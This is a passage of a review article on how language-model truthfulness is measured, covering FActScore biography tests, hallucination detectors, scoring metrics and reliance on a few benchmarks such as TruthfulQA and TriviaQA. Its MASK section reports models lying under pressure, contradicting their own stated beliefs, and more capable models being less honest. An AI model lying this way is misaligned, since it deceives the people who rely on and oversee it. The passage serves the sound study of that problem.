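# How general are claims about the truthfulness of language models? Dependence on a few datasets, and what changes outside them

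## What is being measured when a model is called truthful?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false. A model may give the wrong year for a battle, or summarize an article and include a claim the article never made. Researchers call these errors hallucinations, meaning content that a model states as fact but that is false or not supported by the source it was given. Many researchers measure how often models hallucinate, build tools to catch the errors, or look for training methods that make them rarer. Much of this work uses a few test sets, many of which consist of short encyclopedic facts or biographies. Whether its conclusions hold for other subjects depends first on what the tests measure, because "truthful" has at least three meanings in this field.

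### Factuality, faithfulness and honesty

Factuality means that a model's statements agree with the facts about the world. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training data ends in September 2023. When a user asks about the latest Summer Olympics, the model names the Tokyo Games of 2021. That answer agrees with its training data but has been wrong since Paris 2024. Bang and colleagues would not call it a hallucination, because they reserve the word for output that conflicts with the training data or the user's input. They object to surveys that use the word for any factual error, but that wider usage is common.

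Faithfulness is agreement with a document that the model received. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary saying that the regulator rejected it. That summary is both unfaithful and false, but a summary can also be unfaithful and true. In an example from *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021), a news story mentions only "Mr Juncker", and a machine summary calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. The title and first name were correct but were not in the story. An answer can also be faithful but false. FaithEval, a test that *aiXamine* (2025) includes in its safety suite, contains passages with false premises,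 and a model earns credit for answering as the passage says.

Information that a summary adds to its source can still be true, but estimates of how often it is differ widely. Cao and colleagues checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 summaries of BBC articles. About 15.5% of the items were absent from the article but true, and 14.8% were absent and false, so roughly half of the additions were correct. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) had found that over 90% of additions from outside the article were wrong, in summaries from the same BBC collection. That study used other models, and its annotators marked stretches of text, whereas Cao and colleagues counted single items.

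A model is honest when what it says agrees with what it internally represents as true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty by comparing a model's answers under two kinds of prompt. The first establishes the model's belief by asking a neutral question three times, such as whether there are living woolly mammoths in the San Diego Zoo. The second puts the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some goal. If the model contradicts its neutral answer, it has lied. A model that has a fact wrong and sticks to it counts as honest but inaccurate.

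On this test, Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest. Across 27 models, the rank correlation with training compute was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. The best scores on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard have since reached about 96 out of 100, while many models remain near or below 50. That score gives credit for every answer that is not a lie, including evasions. About 25% to 35% of answers are evasive or come from models with no stable belief on the point.

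"Belief" here means only that a model answers consistently when it is not under pressure. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) considers honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026), which compared more than 30 models for Dutch public bodies, instead calls a model honest if it admits what it does not know. It found that high factuality did not imply honesty in that sense either.

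### From a prompt to a score

To evaluate a model, the evaluator first chooses prompts, which determine the subject and genre of the text it must write (such as a biography, a summary or an explanation). The evaluator then collects the answers and divides them into units. A unit can be a whole answer, a sentence, a span (a marked stretch of words) or an atomic claim (a short statement containing one piece of information). A person or program labels each unit by checking it against evidence, and a formula converts the labels into a number.

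A model asked about the Eiffel Tower might answer, "The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris and opened in 1889. Its frame is wrought iron. Gustave Eiffel's company built it for the Olympic Games." These three sentences make five claims, about the tower's place, date, material, builder and purpose. Only the purpose is wrong, since the tower was built for a World's Fair.

| Unit | Free of error | Score |
|---|---|---|
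| Whole answer | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| Sentence | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Atomic claim | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Span, if the annotator marks "for the Olympic Games" | 20 of 24 words | 83% |
| Span, if the annotator marks "Olympic Games" | 22 of 24 words | 92% |

The 80% in the table is the answer's factual precision, the share of its claims that the evidence supports. The zero at the top follows from a strict but common rule, used in *JointCQ* (2025), that counts a sentence as hallucinated if any claim in it is, and an answer as hallucinated if any sentence is. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) scores a sentence by either the average or the worst (highest) of its claim scores, which would give the last sentence about the tower 0.5 or 1.

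The score depends on the evidence as much as on the unit. Suppose the evaluator checks the answer against a short text that mentions only Paris, 1889 and the World's Fair. The claims about the iron and the builder now lack support, and the score falls from 80% to 40% with no change in the answer. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) sets out the two rules. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination only if a claim contradicts the reference or a specific detail is untrue. Both rules label plainly wrong answers as hallucinations, but only reference faithfulness gives that label to a correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference.

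Studies also differ in how they label claims that nobody can check. *JointCQ* treats them as free of hallucination, whereas Cao and colleagues labelled an unsupported item false if a search found no evidence for or against it. Such conventions are part of a labelling scheme, the rules that set what is labelled, what evidence it is checked against, which labels are used and who assigns them.

### The numbers in the papers

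A detector is a method that flags likely hallucinations in a model's output. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are false, and a detector flags 25 claims, 15 of them false. Its precision, the share of flagged claims that are false, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. (This is different from factual precision.) Its recall, the share of false claims that it flags, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, here 0.67, and it drops sharply if either one is poor. Plain accuracy would overstate how well the detector works, since a program that never flagged anything would be right on 80 of the 100 claims.

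Unlike these figures, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on where the detector's owner sets the threshold for an alarm. It is the chance that the detector gives a random false item a higher suspicion score than a random true one. If two false claims score 0.9 and 0.4, and three true claims score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the false claim ranks higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC also depends on whether the detector scores sentences or claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), detectors on the same datasets did consistently worse on sentences than on claims, and the best sentence-level AUROC was 0.716.

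The problem is worse when scoring spans. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) scored the same detector prediction against character, word, entity and sentence annotations, using the usual metric for each. The scores ranged from 0.27 to 1.00. They conclude that a score describes a detector and a benchmark together.

All of this depends on correct labels, which researchers usually check by having two people label the same items. Raw agreement is misleading when one label is rare, so researchers report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Kappa is observed minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. If two annotators agree on 86 answers out of 100 and each calls half of them false, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.72. If each calls only ten false, chance agreement is 82% and kappa falls to 0.22. Valjakka and colleagues report a high kappa of 0.81 between two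 people on 300 answers. This shows that two people can apply the same rule consistently, but not that the rule is correct.

Human labelling is slow and expensive, so LLM judges, language models that grade a model's answers, now do much of it. Ren and colleagues checked their judge by hand on 150 examples and found 86.4% agreement. But a judge's verdicts depend on its instructions. When Valjakka and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 300 answers from a small model under a faithfulness-style instruction, it wrongly flagged 144 answers and missed no hallucinations. When instructed to grade factual correctness instead, it wrongly flagged 40 answers and missed 17 hallucinations.

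A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. A researcher records the activations for statements already labelled true or false, trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart, and tests it on new statements. Probes take little compute to run, but they require access to the model's internals and depend heavily on the labelled examples.

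### Four kinds of claim

Papers on truthfulness tend to announce one of four things, usually in general terms.

The claim "Model A is more truthful than model B" holds generally only if A still ranks above B when the questions move from history to medicine, from famous entities to obscure ones, and from short answers to long ones, and when the labelling scheme changes. The claim also needs a definition of "truthful", since the MASK results for accuracy and honesty run in opposite directions. It should be reported with how often each model declined to answer because, as Bang and colleagues point out, a refusal prevents a hallucination without adding any knowledge.

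A claim that a training method reduces hallucination rests on comparing a model before and after training. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026), for example, GPT-4o-mini scores answers from 0 to 10 under the instruction "You are NOT a harsh critic", and any score below 5 counts as a hallucination. The rubric describes 4 to 5 as "noticeable problems", so an answer with noticeable problems can pass. A lower hallucination rate here means that GPT-4o-mini scored fewer answers below 5. Showing that the method reduces hallucination in general would require test prompts of a kind absent from the training, a judge that played no part in the training, and some human checking of the judge's verdicts. It would also require a count of the claims the model still makes, because a model that learns to make two safe claims instead of ten will raise its factual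 precision without knowing anything more.

A claim that a detector finds hallucinations depends heavily on where the errors in its test data came from. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, list seven properties a good detection benchmark should have, including naturally occurring errors, labels verified by people, several models and several subject areas. None of the 23 existing benchmarks they examined had all seven, though their own new one does. A trained classifier reached an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval, where a language model had been asked to write the hallucinations, but 66% to 69% on two sets of natural errors. Detectors can also fail when the task changes. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, tested a classifier trained on dialogue. Its F1, weighted across true and false items, was 0.74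 to 0.83 on one dialogue benchmark but 0.49 to 0.53 on parts of HaluEval, which is about the same as guessing.

The claim that models represent truth internally usually rests on a probe that separates true statements from false ones, but the probe may be detecting some other difference between them. If every test sentence places a city in a country, for example, a probe could succeed by detecting which names often occur together. To support a general claim, the probe must also work on unfamiliar subjects, negated sentences and other kinds of falsehood, such as lies under pressure. The labels also need a clear definition. *HACK* (2025) adopts a distinction from earlier work by Evans and colleagues between an answer that departs from the model's own "beliefs" and one that is simply incorrect. If a model is sincerely mistaken about a date, a probe for factuality should mark its statement as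 false, while a probe for honesty should mark it as something the model holds true. A test made only of facts the model knows well would not distinguish the two probes.

### Monoculture

Monoculture here means that many separate findings rely on the same data. They can also share labelling rules. Valjakka and colleagues reviewed five well-known detector papers and found that, on short-answer questions, all of them labelled answers by comparing them with the dataset's reference answers, several by counting overlapping words with a cut-off of 0.3 or 0.5. A fault in the shared data or rules affects every study that uses them. Bang and colleagues found incorrect reference answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. A model that correctly answers a question with an incorrect reference answer loses marks in every paper that uses that question.

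Repeating a study on the same data can expose a programming error or a lucky run, but it can't show how the result would change on other data. Suppose a training method's benefit varies across datasets with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and each study adds a sampling error of 1 point. The squared error of the average over all studies is 5² divided by the number of datasets, plus 1² divided by the number of studies. Ten studies on one dataset leave an error of 5.0 points, barely better than the 5.1 points of a single study, while ten studies on ten different datasets reduce it to 1.6. This calculation overstates the benefit of repetition, because it assumes that each study uses new questions, and studies that share a benchmark usually share its questions too.

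## Why did biographies become the usual test of long answers?

Researchers often measure how much of a long answer is true by asking a model to write a biography. This practice comes mostly from *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a score of the same name, now usually written FActScore. Grading whole answers or sentences was too coarse, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of its sentences mixed claims that Wikipedia supported with claims that it did not. Short questions could not replace long answers as a test, because all three systems in the study made more errors towards the end of a biography than at the start.

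### The 2023 study

Min and colleagues drew 183 people from Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, choosing only people with their own Wikipedia pages. They spread the sample evenly over five levels of fame and four regions of the world. They gave the prompt "Tell me a bio of", followed by each name, to InstructGPT and ChatGPT, two OpenAI models, and to PerplexityAI, which searches the web before answering.

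Simple rules filtered out refusals. InstructGPT cut the remaining biographies into atomic claims, and freelancers corrected its work, splitting some claims and merging others. A second group of freelancers, experienced in fact-checking, compared each claim with the English Wikipedia and labelled it Supported, Not-supported or Irrelevant. Not-supported covers claims that Wikipedia contradicts as well as claims for which it has no evidence. Irrelevant covers claims about somebody else and claims that depend on an earlier error. For example, Wikipedia did not support the claim that the performer Ylona Garcia had appeared in a certain programme, so the fact-checkers labelled the further claim that the programme was a TV show Irrelevant.

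| System | FActScore | Supported | Not-supported | Irrelevant | Refused to answer | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 26.3 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 34.7 |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 40.8 |

Two people labelled the same tenth of the data. They agreed on 96% of claims for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. If both used each label about as often as the table shows, agreement was still good after correcting for chance, with kappas of roughly 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73.

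### What the formula counts

For one biography *y* and one source of evidence *C*, here the English Wikipedia, the score is the factual precision described earlier. A model *M* gets the average over its biographies:

f(y) = (claims in y that C supports) / (all claims in y)

FActScore(M) = average of f(y) over the prompts that M answers

The score is the average of each biography's percentage of supported claims, so each person counts equally however much the model writes about them. If one biography has 10 claims, all supported, and another has 40 claims with 10 supported, the score is 62.5%, although only 40% of the 50 claims are supported.

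Irrelevant claims stay in the denominator, as the table shows. ChatGPT's score of 58.3% is its 50.0% for supported claims divided by the 85.8% of prompts it answered. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person, and irrelevant claims lowered its score more than unsupported ones did. Without the irrelevant claims, it would have scored about 85%.

The score excludes refusals. If each refusal counted as zero, ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT would shrink from 15.8 points to 7.7. That rule would be harsh, since refusing is often better than inventing a biography, but it shows that about half the lead depends on excluding refusals.

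The score does not penalize missing information either. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but omits how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. They advise reporting the share of refusals and the number of claims alongside the score. In their larger automated comparison, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT made 37.

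Later work has tried to penalize short answers. *FactCorrector* (2026) defines recall as the number of supported claims divided by a target K, capped at 1, and combines it with precision into an F1 score. With K set at 10, an answer that makes two safe, true claims has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.2, so its F1 is 0.33. An answer with ten claims, eight of them supported, has an F1 of 0.8.

### A genre that fits the assumptions

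The formula rests on three assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source's pieces of information neither conflict nor overlap. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates these assumptions.

Min and colleagues chose biographies because they fit these assumptions "to a reasonable degree". Biographies consist of objective and specific statements, and Wikipedia covers people well and is fairly consistent about them. People also vary widely in nationality, profession and fame. These reasons don't justify the assumption of equal weight, under which a wrong nationality lowers a model's score as much as a wrong film title.

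The other two assumptions held up fairly well. Labellers rarely disagreed, though about 70% of their disagreements concerned claims that were open to debate, such as whether the actor Chadwick Boseman "was a producer" when he had produced one music video. To test Wikipedia's coverage, the researchers searched the whole web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about obscure people and found support for three.

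Researchers chose biographies because they are easy to check, without drawing on a record of what people ask. Many ordinary requests break at least one of the test's assumptions. An explanation of why a war began is open to dispute, one claim in a piece of medical advice may matter far more than the rest, and the literature on a new drug may contradict itself. Min and colleagues say that their score, FActScore, does not apply to nuanced, open-ended or debatable facts, or to sources that often conflict. It therefore measures how often a model errs where errors are easy to establish, and the error rate elsewhere could be higher or lower. Even among biographies, the average score depends on which people are included, since ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as they became more obscure.

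The same researchers ran one small trial outside biographies. They wrote ten prompts asking ChatGPT to summarize research papers on language processing, and checked the claims in its answers against an archive of such papers. They labeled 66.2% of the claims as supported. Their automatic scorer, which retrieves passages and has a language model judge each claim, gave 73.6%.

Min and colleagues considered this gap of 7.4 points comparable to the gaps on biographies, and took it as a sign that the score could generalize. The comparison is generous, because although one version of the scorer missed the human score for ChatGPT's biographies by 6.8 points, the best version missed it by only 0.4. That same version was 9.9 points off for PerplexityAI, so the headline error of under 2% requires choosing the right version for each system. The trial also involved only one model and ten prompts. They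 called it "a very small-scale experiment" and urged others to run larger ones.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) goes further and says that FActScore's method of extracting claims applies only to biographies. The worked examples in the original extraction prompt include sentences about an actor's film debut and a record producer's clients. But a researcher can replace the examples, so this obstacle seems smaller than the assumptions about evidence.

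### How the biographies spread

Other groups were using the score within four months of its release, and some still use the original labels. *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) reuses 157 ChatGPT biographies and their claim labels, the same number that ChatGPT wrote for the 183 people. GPT-4o transferred each claim's label to the words the claim came from, and the researchers checked and corrected the result. If a claim about a birth date was false, for instance, the date was labeled a hallucinated entity. The paper uses "entity" for any meaningful unit of text. The set contains 18,785 entities, 15% of them hallucinated.

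Yeh and colleagues used biographies written by ChatGPT to test five detectors that look for uncertainty in the probabilities a model assigns to each word. With Llama3-8B supplying the probabilities, the best detector reached an AUROC of 0.78, and three of the five reached only 0.57. The full test covered 17 models, but all of them scored ChatGPT's text, so the results do not show how well a model's uncertainty reveals errors in its own writing. Among named entities, people's names had the lowest error rate, 13.4%, probably because every biography prompt supplied one.

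Wikipedia is less well suited to checking biographies in other languages. In *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore*, Vu, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) machine-translated the original claims into eight languages. They also collected 100 new biographies each from GPT-4 and Gemini Pro in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali, and hired native speakers to label them. Checking the Bengali biographies against English Wikipedia gave more accurate verdicts than checking them against Bengali Wikipedia, even for local figures. The scores covered only relevant biographies, so the 40 irrelevant ones that Gemini Pro wrote in Bengali did not lower its score.

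*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) began a separate line of biography tests. Its benchmark compares generated biographies of computer scientists with lists of known facts. The post *Observations for doing debate with models behind APIs* describes a similar set, in which one entry records that the philosopher Aaron Sloman held a chair in artificial intelligence at the University of Birmingham. The check reverses FActScore's procedure by starting from the known facts, so an invented prize doesn't lower the score unless it conflicts with something on the list.

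Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, used biographies of 524 computer scientists to test a statistical method for combining cheap and expensive judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the biographies, and the majority vote of five of its own judgments was treated as the truth. To justify this, they cite Du and colleagues' finding of over 95% agreement with human annotators, which predates Gemini 2.5 Pro.

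Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) also used language models for most of the labelling in *SeSE*. They kept the FActScore prompt and took names from the part of the original data without human labels, dropping anyone with a short Wikipedia page. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash wrote the biographies. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 labelled the claims, and people decided the label only when those two models disagreed.

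Their worked example, on the former Seychelles president Danny Faure, shows how debatable the claims in a biography can be. The claim that he focused on social development as president counts as false for lack of direct evidence, while the claim that he is recognized for contributing to sustainable development counts as true. A third claim, that he had been environment minister, counts as false, but this error arose when the biography was split into claims. The biography itself correctly called him finance minister.

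By September 2026, the name FActScore covered tests that were not necessarily about people. *It's All Training* (2026) reports a FActScore for answers to "what do you know about" questions on 500 subjects of Wikipedia articles, with DeepSeek-V3 extracting the claims.

### True claims about a man who never lived

Because FActScore checks claims one at a time, it can give a perfect score to a biography of somebody who never existed. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, give an example that Llama-13b-chat wrote about "Dick Hanley". It describes an Olympic swimmer, born in 1936, who swam for the University of Michigan and died at Stanford University Hospital in 1970. The swimmer in fact died in 2022. The Dick Hanley who died at Stanford in 1970 was a football coach, born in 1894. The biography scores 100% because Wikipedia supports each of its claims for one man or the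 other.

To measure the problem, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names shared by several people and gave models Wikipedia passages that could be about more than one of them. Their corrected score, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, matches the group to a single Wikipedia page, and checks every claim against that page. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models with both FActScore and D-FActScore.

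| | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama beats Tulu on the first score because it was good at copying sentences from the passages, and copied claims count as supported. It loses on the second because it was worse at telling the people apart.

Gaps this large are not typical, because the test used only ambiguous names. The original automatic scorer also searched only the named person's own page, which should catch many such mixtures. Checking against all of Wikipedia removes that protection and tends to raise scores. Vu and colleagues found an average gain of about 3 points over checking a single page, though much of that may come from true claims that the page omits.

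The underlying weakness is not limited to shared names. Chiang and Lee give the example of two true facts, that Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain and that Tokyo has about 14 million people, which become nonsense when joined with "because". A model has many more chances to make this mistake in an explanation than in a biography, which is largely a list of separate facts.

### The case for biographies

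One good reason biographies have lasted as a test is that labellers mostly agree on what is true in them. The native speakers whom Vu and colleagues hired reached kappas of 0.73 to 0.80 in three languages. Without such agreement, a difference between two models may only reflect who labelled which answers. Biographies are also easy to check, because much of the evidence about a person is on one page, and a program can do a rough version of the work. The task also resembles real use. Chiang and Lee note that people often search for names online and will probably ask chatbots about them too.

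Biographies are also useful for comparisons, because a researcher can change the fame or nationality of the subjects while keeping the prompt and the kind of text the same. This is hard to do with a mixed set of questions. When Min and colleagues automatically scored 12 models and a set of human-written biographies, the results from their two best scorers correlated at 0.99. The ranking stayed mostly the same when they used random subsets of the 500 people.

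These comparisons hold within one study, where the people, prompt and judge are the same. Comparing scores across studies can mislead, even when the tests share a name. ChatGPT scored 58.3% in 2023, so about 42% of its claims earned no credit, while Zhao and colleagues report that 28% of DeepSeek-V3.1's claims were false. This difference is not evidence of progress between the two models, because the later figure excludes people with short Wikipedia pages, relies mainly on labels from other language models, and averages the biographies with paragraphs on other subjects.

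## How much of the evidence comes from the same few datasets?

Most research communities in machine learning rely heavily on a few datasets, and this concentration increased between 2015 and 2020. Koch, Denton and colleagues measured it in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021) using Papers With Code, a public catalogue that links papers to the datasets they use. Their main analysis covered 26,691 papers and 2,063 datasets across 133 research tasks, such as image generation.

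For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The coefficient is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often, and it approaches 1 if they use one dataset almost exclusively. It equals the average difference in use across all pairs of datasets, divided by twice the average use. Suppose a task has four datasets, and researchers have used one 70 times and the others 10 times each. The average difference over the six pairs is 30 and the average use is 25, so the coefficient is 30/50, or 0.60.

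By 2020, the median Gini coefficient across tasks was also 0.60. Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 in five years, after adjusting for the size and age of each task. Datasets from just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all dataset uses.

The trend towards concentration was weaker in language research, where most work on truthfulness belongs, and its direction depended on the details of the statistical model. Language researchers also relied less on datasets made for other tasks, which accounted for 27.4% of use in the median language task, compared with 57.8% across all tasks. These figures stop two years before ChatGPT appeared, so they don't cover what truthfulness researchers do now. Even a low coefficient wouldn't guarantee variety, since a field that used only two datasets equally often would score 0.

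Koch and colleagues consider some concentration "necessary and healthy". Researchers have to work on the same benchmark for a while to find out whether it is any good, and they need a common measure to compare results. Research on models for satellite images and other geographic data has too little concentration. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) found 401 benchmarks in 152 papers. The three most popular accounted for only 10.6% of evaluations, and about a third of the papers used none of the top ten.

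In a 2022 AIhub interview, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research*, Koch stressed that the study had measured concentration in dataset use but had not tested whether it distorts scientific progress. Koch said one reason for the concentration is that researchers may know of a more suitable dataset but need a widely recognized one for others to take their paper seriously.

### The standard question sets

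Searches of the literature on hallucination and uncertainty found no comparable count for truthfulness research, and surveys give only a rough impression. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that researchers had widely used the TriviaQA dataset to test methods for estimating a model's uncertainty, while many other benchmarks had few users. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) notes that hallucination benchmarks often cover a single task. But it reviewed only 30 of 157 candidate papers, and dropped 58 because the full text was unavailable, so a tally of its sources would not represent the field.

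The papers themselves provide partial evidence. Four sets keep recurring in them: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, HaluEval and TruthfulQA.

TriviaQA contains about 95,000 questions written by trivia enthusiasts, most of which ask for a name, date, place or title. It was designed as a reading test, with documents supplied, but hallucination researchers often leave out the documents so that the model must answer from memory. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) estimates that about 16% of TriviaQA's questions are ambiguous.

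Natural Questions consists of real Google searches paired with passages from Wikipedia. Researchers normally test models on 3,610 questions from its open version, which leaves out the passages. People word searches loosely, and AmbigQA, an extension of the dataset, found that over half of these queries were ambiguous. For example, two things may share a name, or the answer may have changed over time. A model can then be marked wrong for an answer that is correct on another reading of the question.

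HaluEval has 35,000 items covering question answering, dialogue, summarization and general requests. According to *PoLLMgraph* (2024), ChatGPT was told to write false answers for the first three, and then picked the most plausible ones.

Studies often use several smaller or more specialized datasets alongside these four. SciQ covers science, PopQA covers little-known entities, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Like TriviaQA and Natural Questions, they have short answers that a program can compare with an answer key, so researchers can score thousands of them quickly.

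### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, politics and conspiracies. The questions are meant to draw out false beliefs that a model could have learned from people. Each question comes with lists of correct and incorrect answers, and the median question length is nine words.

TruthfulQA's questions were chosen to invite mistakes, so a model's score doesn't estimate how often it errs on health or law in general. The dataset also tests an unusual kind of error. The typical wrong answer is a popular myth, whereas someone who answers a TriviaQA question wrongly usually doesn't know the answer. More knowledge should help with ignorance, but it may not help with myths if the extra training text repeats them. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) reports that the original TruthfulQA study found larger models more prone to misconceptions.

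The answer key also has faults. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) reports that the key lacked many apparently correct answers given by models. The researchers checked every question against sources such as government agencies and updated 238 entries, 29% of the set, because correct answers were missing or out of date. One revised question asks for cities that get more rainfall than Seattle. A short list can't include every correct answer, so a model that names an unlisted city may be marked wrong.

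Two papers that report a TruthfulQA score may also have used different questions. *MALM* (2025), which presents a method for reducing hallucinations, used a version with 790 questions, setting aside 632 for training and testing on the other 158. With so few test questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, compared with 3.4 points for the full set of 817.

### What recent papers test on

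Four detectors published in 2026 use quite different methods, but their test data overlap much more. *CausalGaze* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses which connections between words matter inside the model. *Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) uses gradients, which measure how sensitive a given reply is to each of the model's parameters. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) looks for internal patterns that carry over from one model to another. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) combines a model's answer with the model's own judgment of it.

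| Paper | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | Natural Questions | Other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | SciQ |
| Kamat and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | SciQ, PopQA |
| Deng and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Conversation, maths, code and agent tasks |
| *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | MMLU |

The table shows that such overlap exists but can't show how common it is, because some of these papers were found by searching for the datasets' names.

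Papers that share a dataset often share the same questions. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) and *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) all describe the same 3,610 questions from the open version of Natural Questions. With TriviaQA, researchers tend to sample from one part of the dataset, which has 9,961 questions once duplicates are removed. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) drew 3,000 of them, and *The Illusion of Progress* used 3,842. If both samples were random, they would share about 1,160 questions. *The Illusion of Progress* uses these standard datasets even though it criticizes how researchers evaluate detectors.

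To show that a method generalizes, researchers often test it on another dataset from the same list. *MALM* added Natural Questions and TriviaQA for this purpose. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) pairs the two because real searches are less stylized than trivia questions. Agreement between them is some evidence that a method generalizes, but both datasets ask for short facts, so it reveals little about explanations, summaries or advice.

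*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detection methods on what the paper calls "3 high-stakes domains". These are 50 questions each from TruthfulQA, Natural Questions and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The hallucination rate differed by a factor of 37 between domains, so a detector could beat guessing just by recognizing which dataset a question came from. This makes the pooled results, including the best method's AUROC of 0.688, hard to interpret.

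Results on the standard sets sometimes agree closely and sometimes diverge. Kamat and colleagues' detector correctly judged 74.3% to 76.2% of one 3-billion-parameter model's answers, depending on which of the four sets they used. Kong and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT, an older detector that asks a model the same question several times and looks for contradictions. With Llama-2-7B, its AUROC was 0.73 on TriviaQA but 0.53, barely better than guessing, on TruthfulQA. This may be because a model repeats a myth consistently, which leaves no contradictions to find. But with Qwen2-7B both scores were about 0.62, so the gap depends on the model as well as the questions.

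The choice of dataset can also affect which result a paper emphasizes. Kong and colleagues' abstract highlights an improvement of over 3.3% on TruthfulQA compared with the best earlier detectors. They found a gain of about that size with Qwen2-7B, where AUROC rose from 0.839 to 0.868, but they report an uncertainty of ±0.031 for the new figure. With Llama-2-7B, the new detector beat the best earlier one by 0.0002.

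Some researchers test well beyond trivia. Deng and colleagues tested their detector on maths, code and agent tasks. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (2026) uses twelve datasets, including medical exam questions and maths problems in English, Bengali, Japanese and Thai. The subjects vary widely, but all twelve datasets consist of short statements or questions with a definite answer, and none requires the model to produce a long piece of factual writing.

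### Why the alternatives go unused

Researchers have other benchmarks to choose from. Chen and colleagues list 23 earlier ones for hallucination detection alone. Most contain naturally occurring model errors, human labels, and text from more than one subject area.

Even this kind of inventory involves judgment. Belikova and Rykov place the FAVABench dataset among those with artificially inserted errors, but Huang and Lane describe it as about 1,000 model answers in which people marked the errors.

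Practical obstacles rule out many of the alternatives. Chen and colleagues wanted to test detectors on answers that a model had written from documents supplied to it, and found five earlier datasets of such answers. One, FACTS, had been released without the models' answers. Another, DelucionQA, covers only questions about a car manual. Of the three they could use, HaluEval has answers that are false by design, and only 100 examples in Dolly suited their purpose. That left RAGTruth, with 989 question-answering examples, as the only sizeable set of natural errors.

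Researchers may use the same data as everyone else because the alternatives are too narrow, too small or unavailable. This explanation reflects better on them than habit or the pursuit of prestige, but it doesn't make the resulting evidence any broader.

### Different names, shared sources

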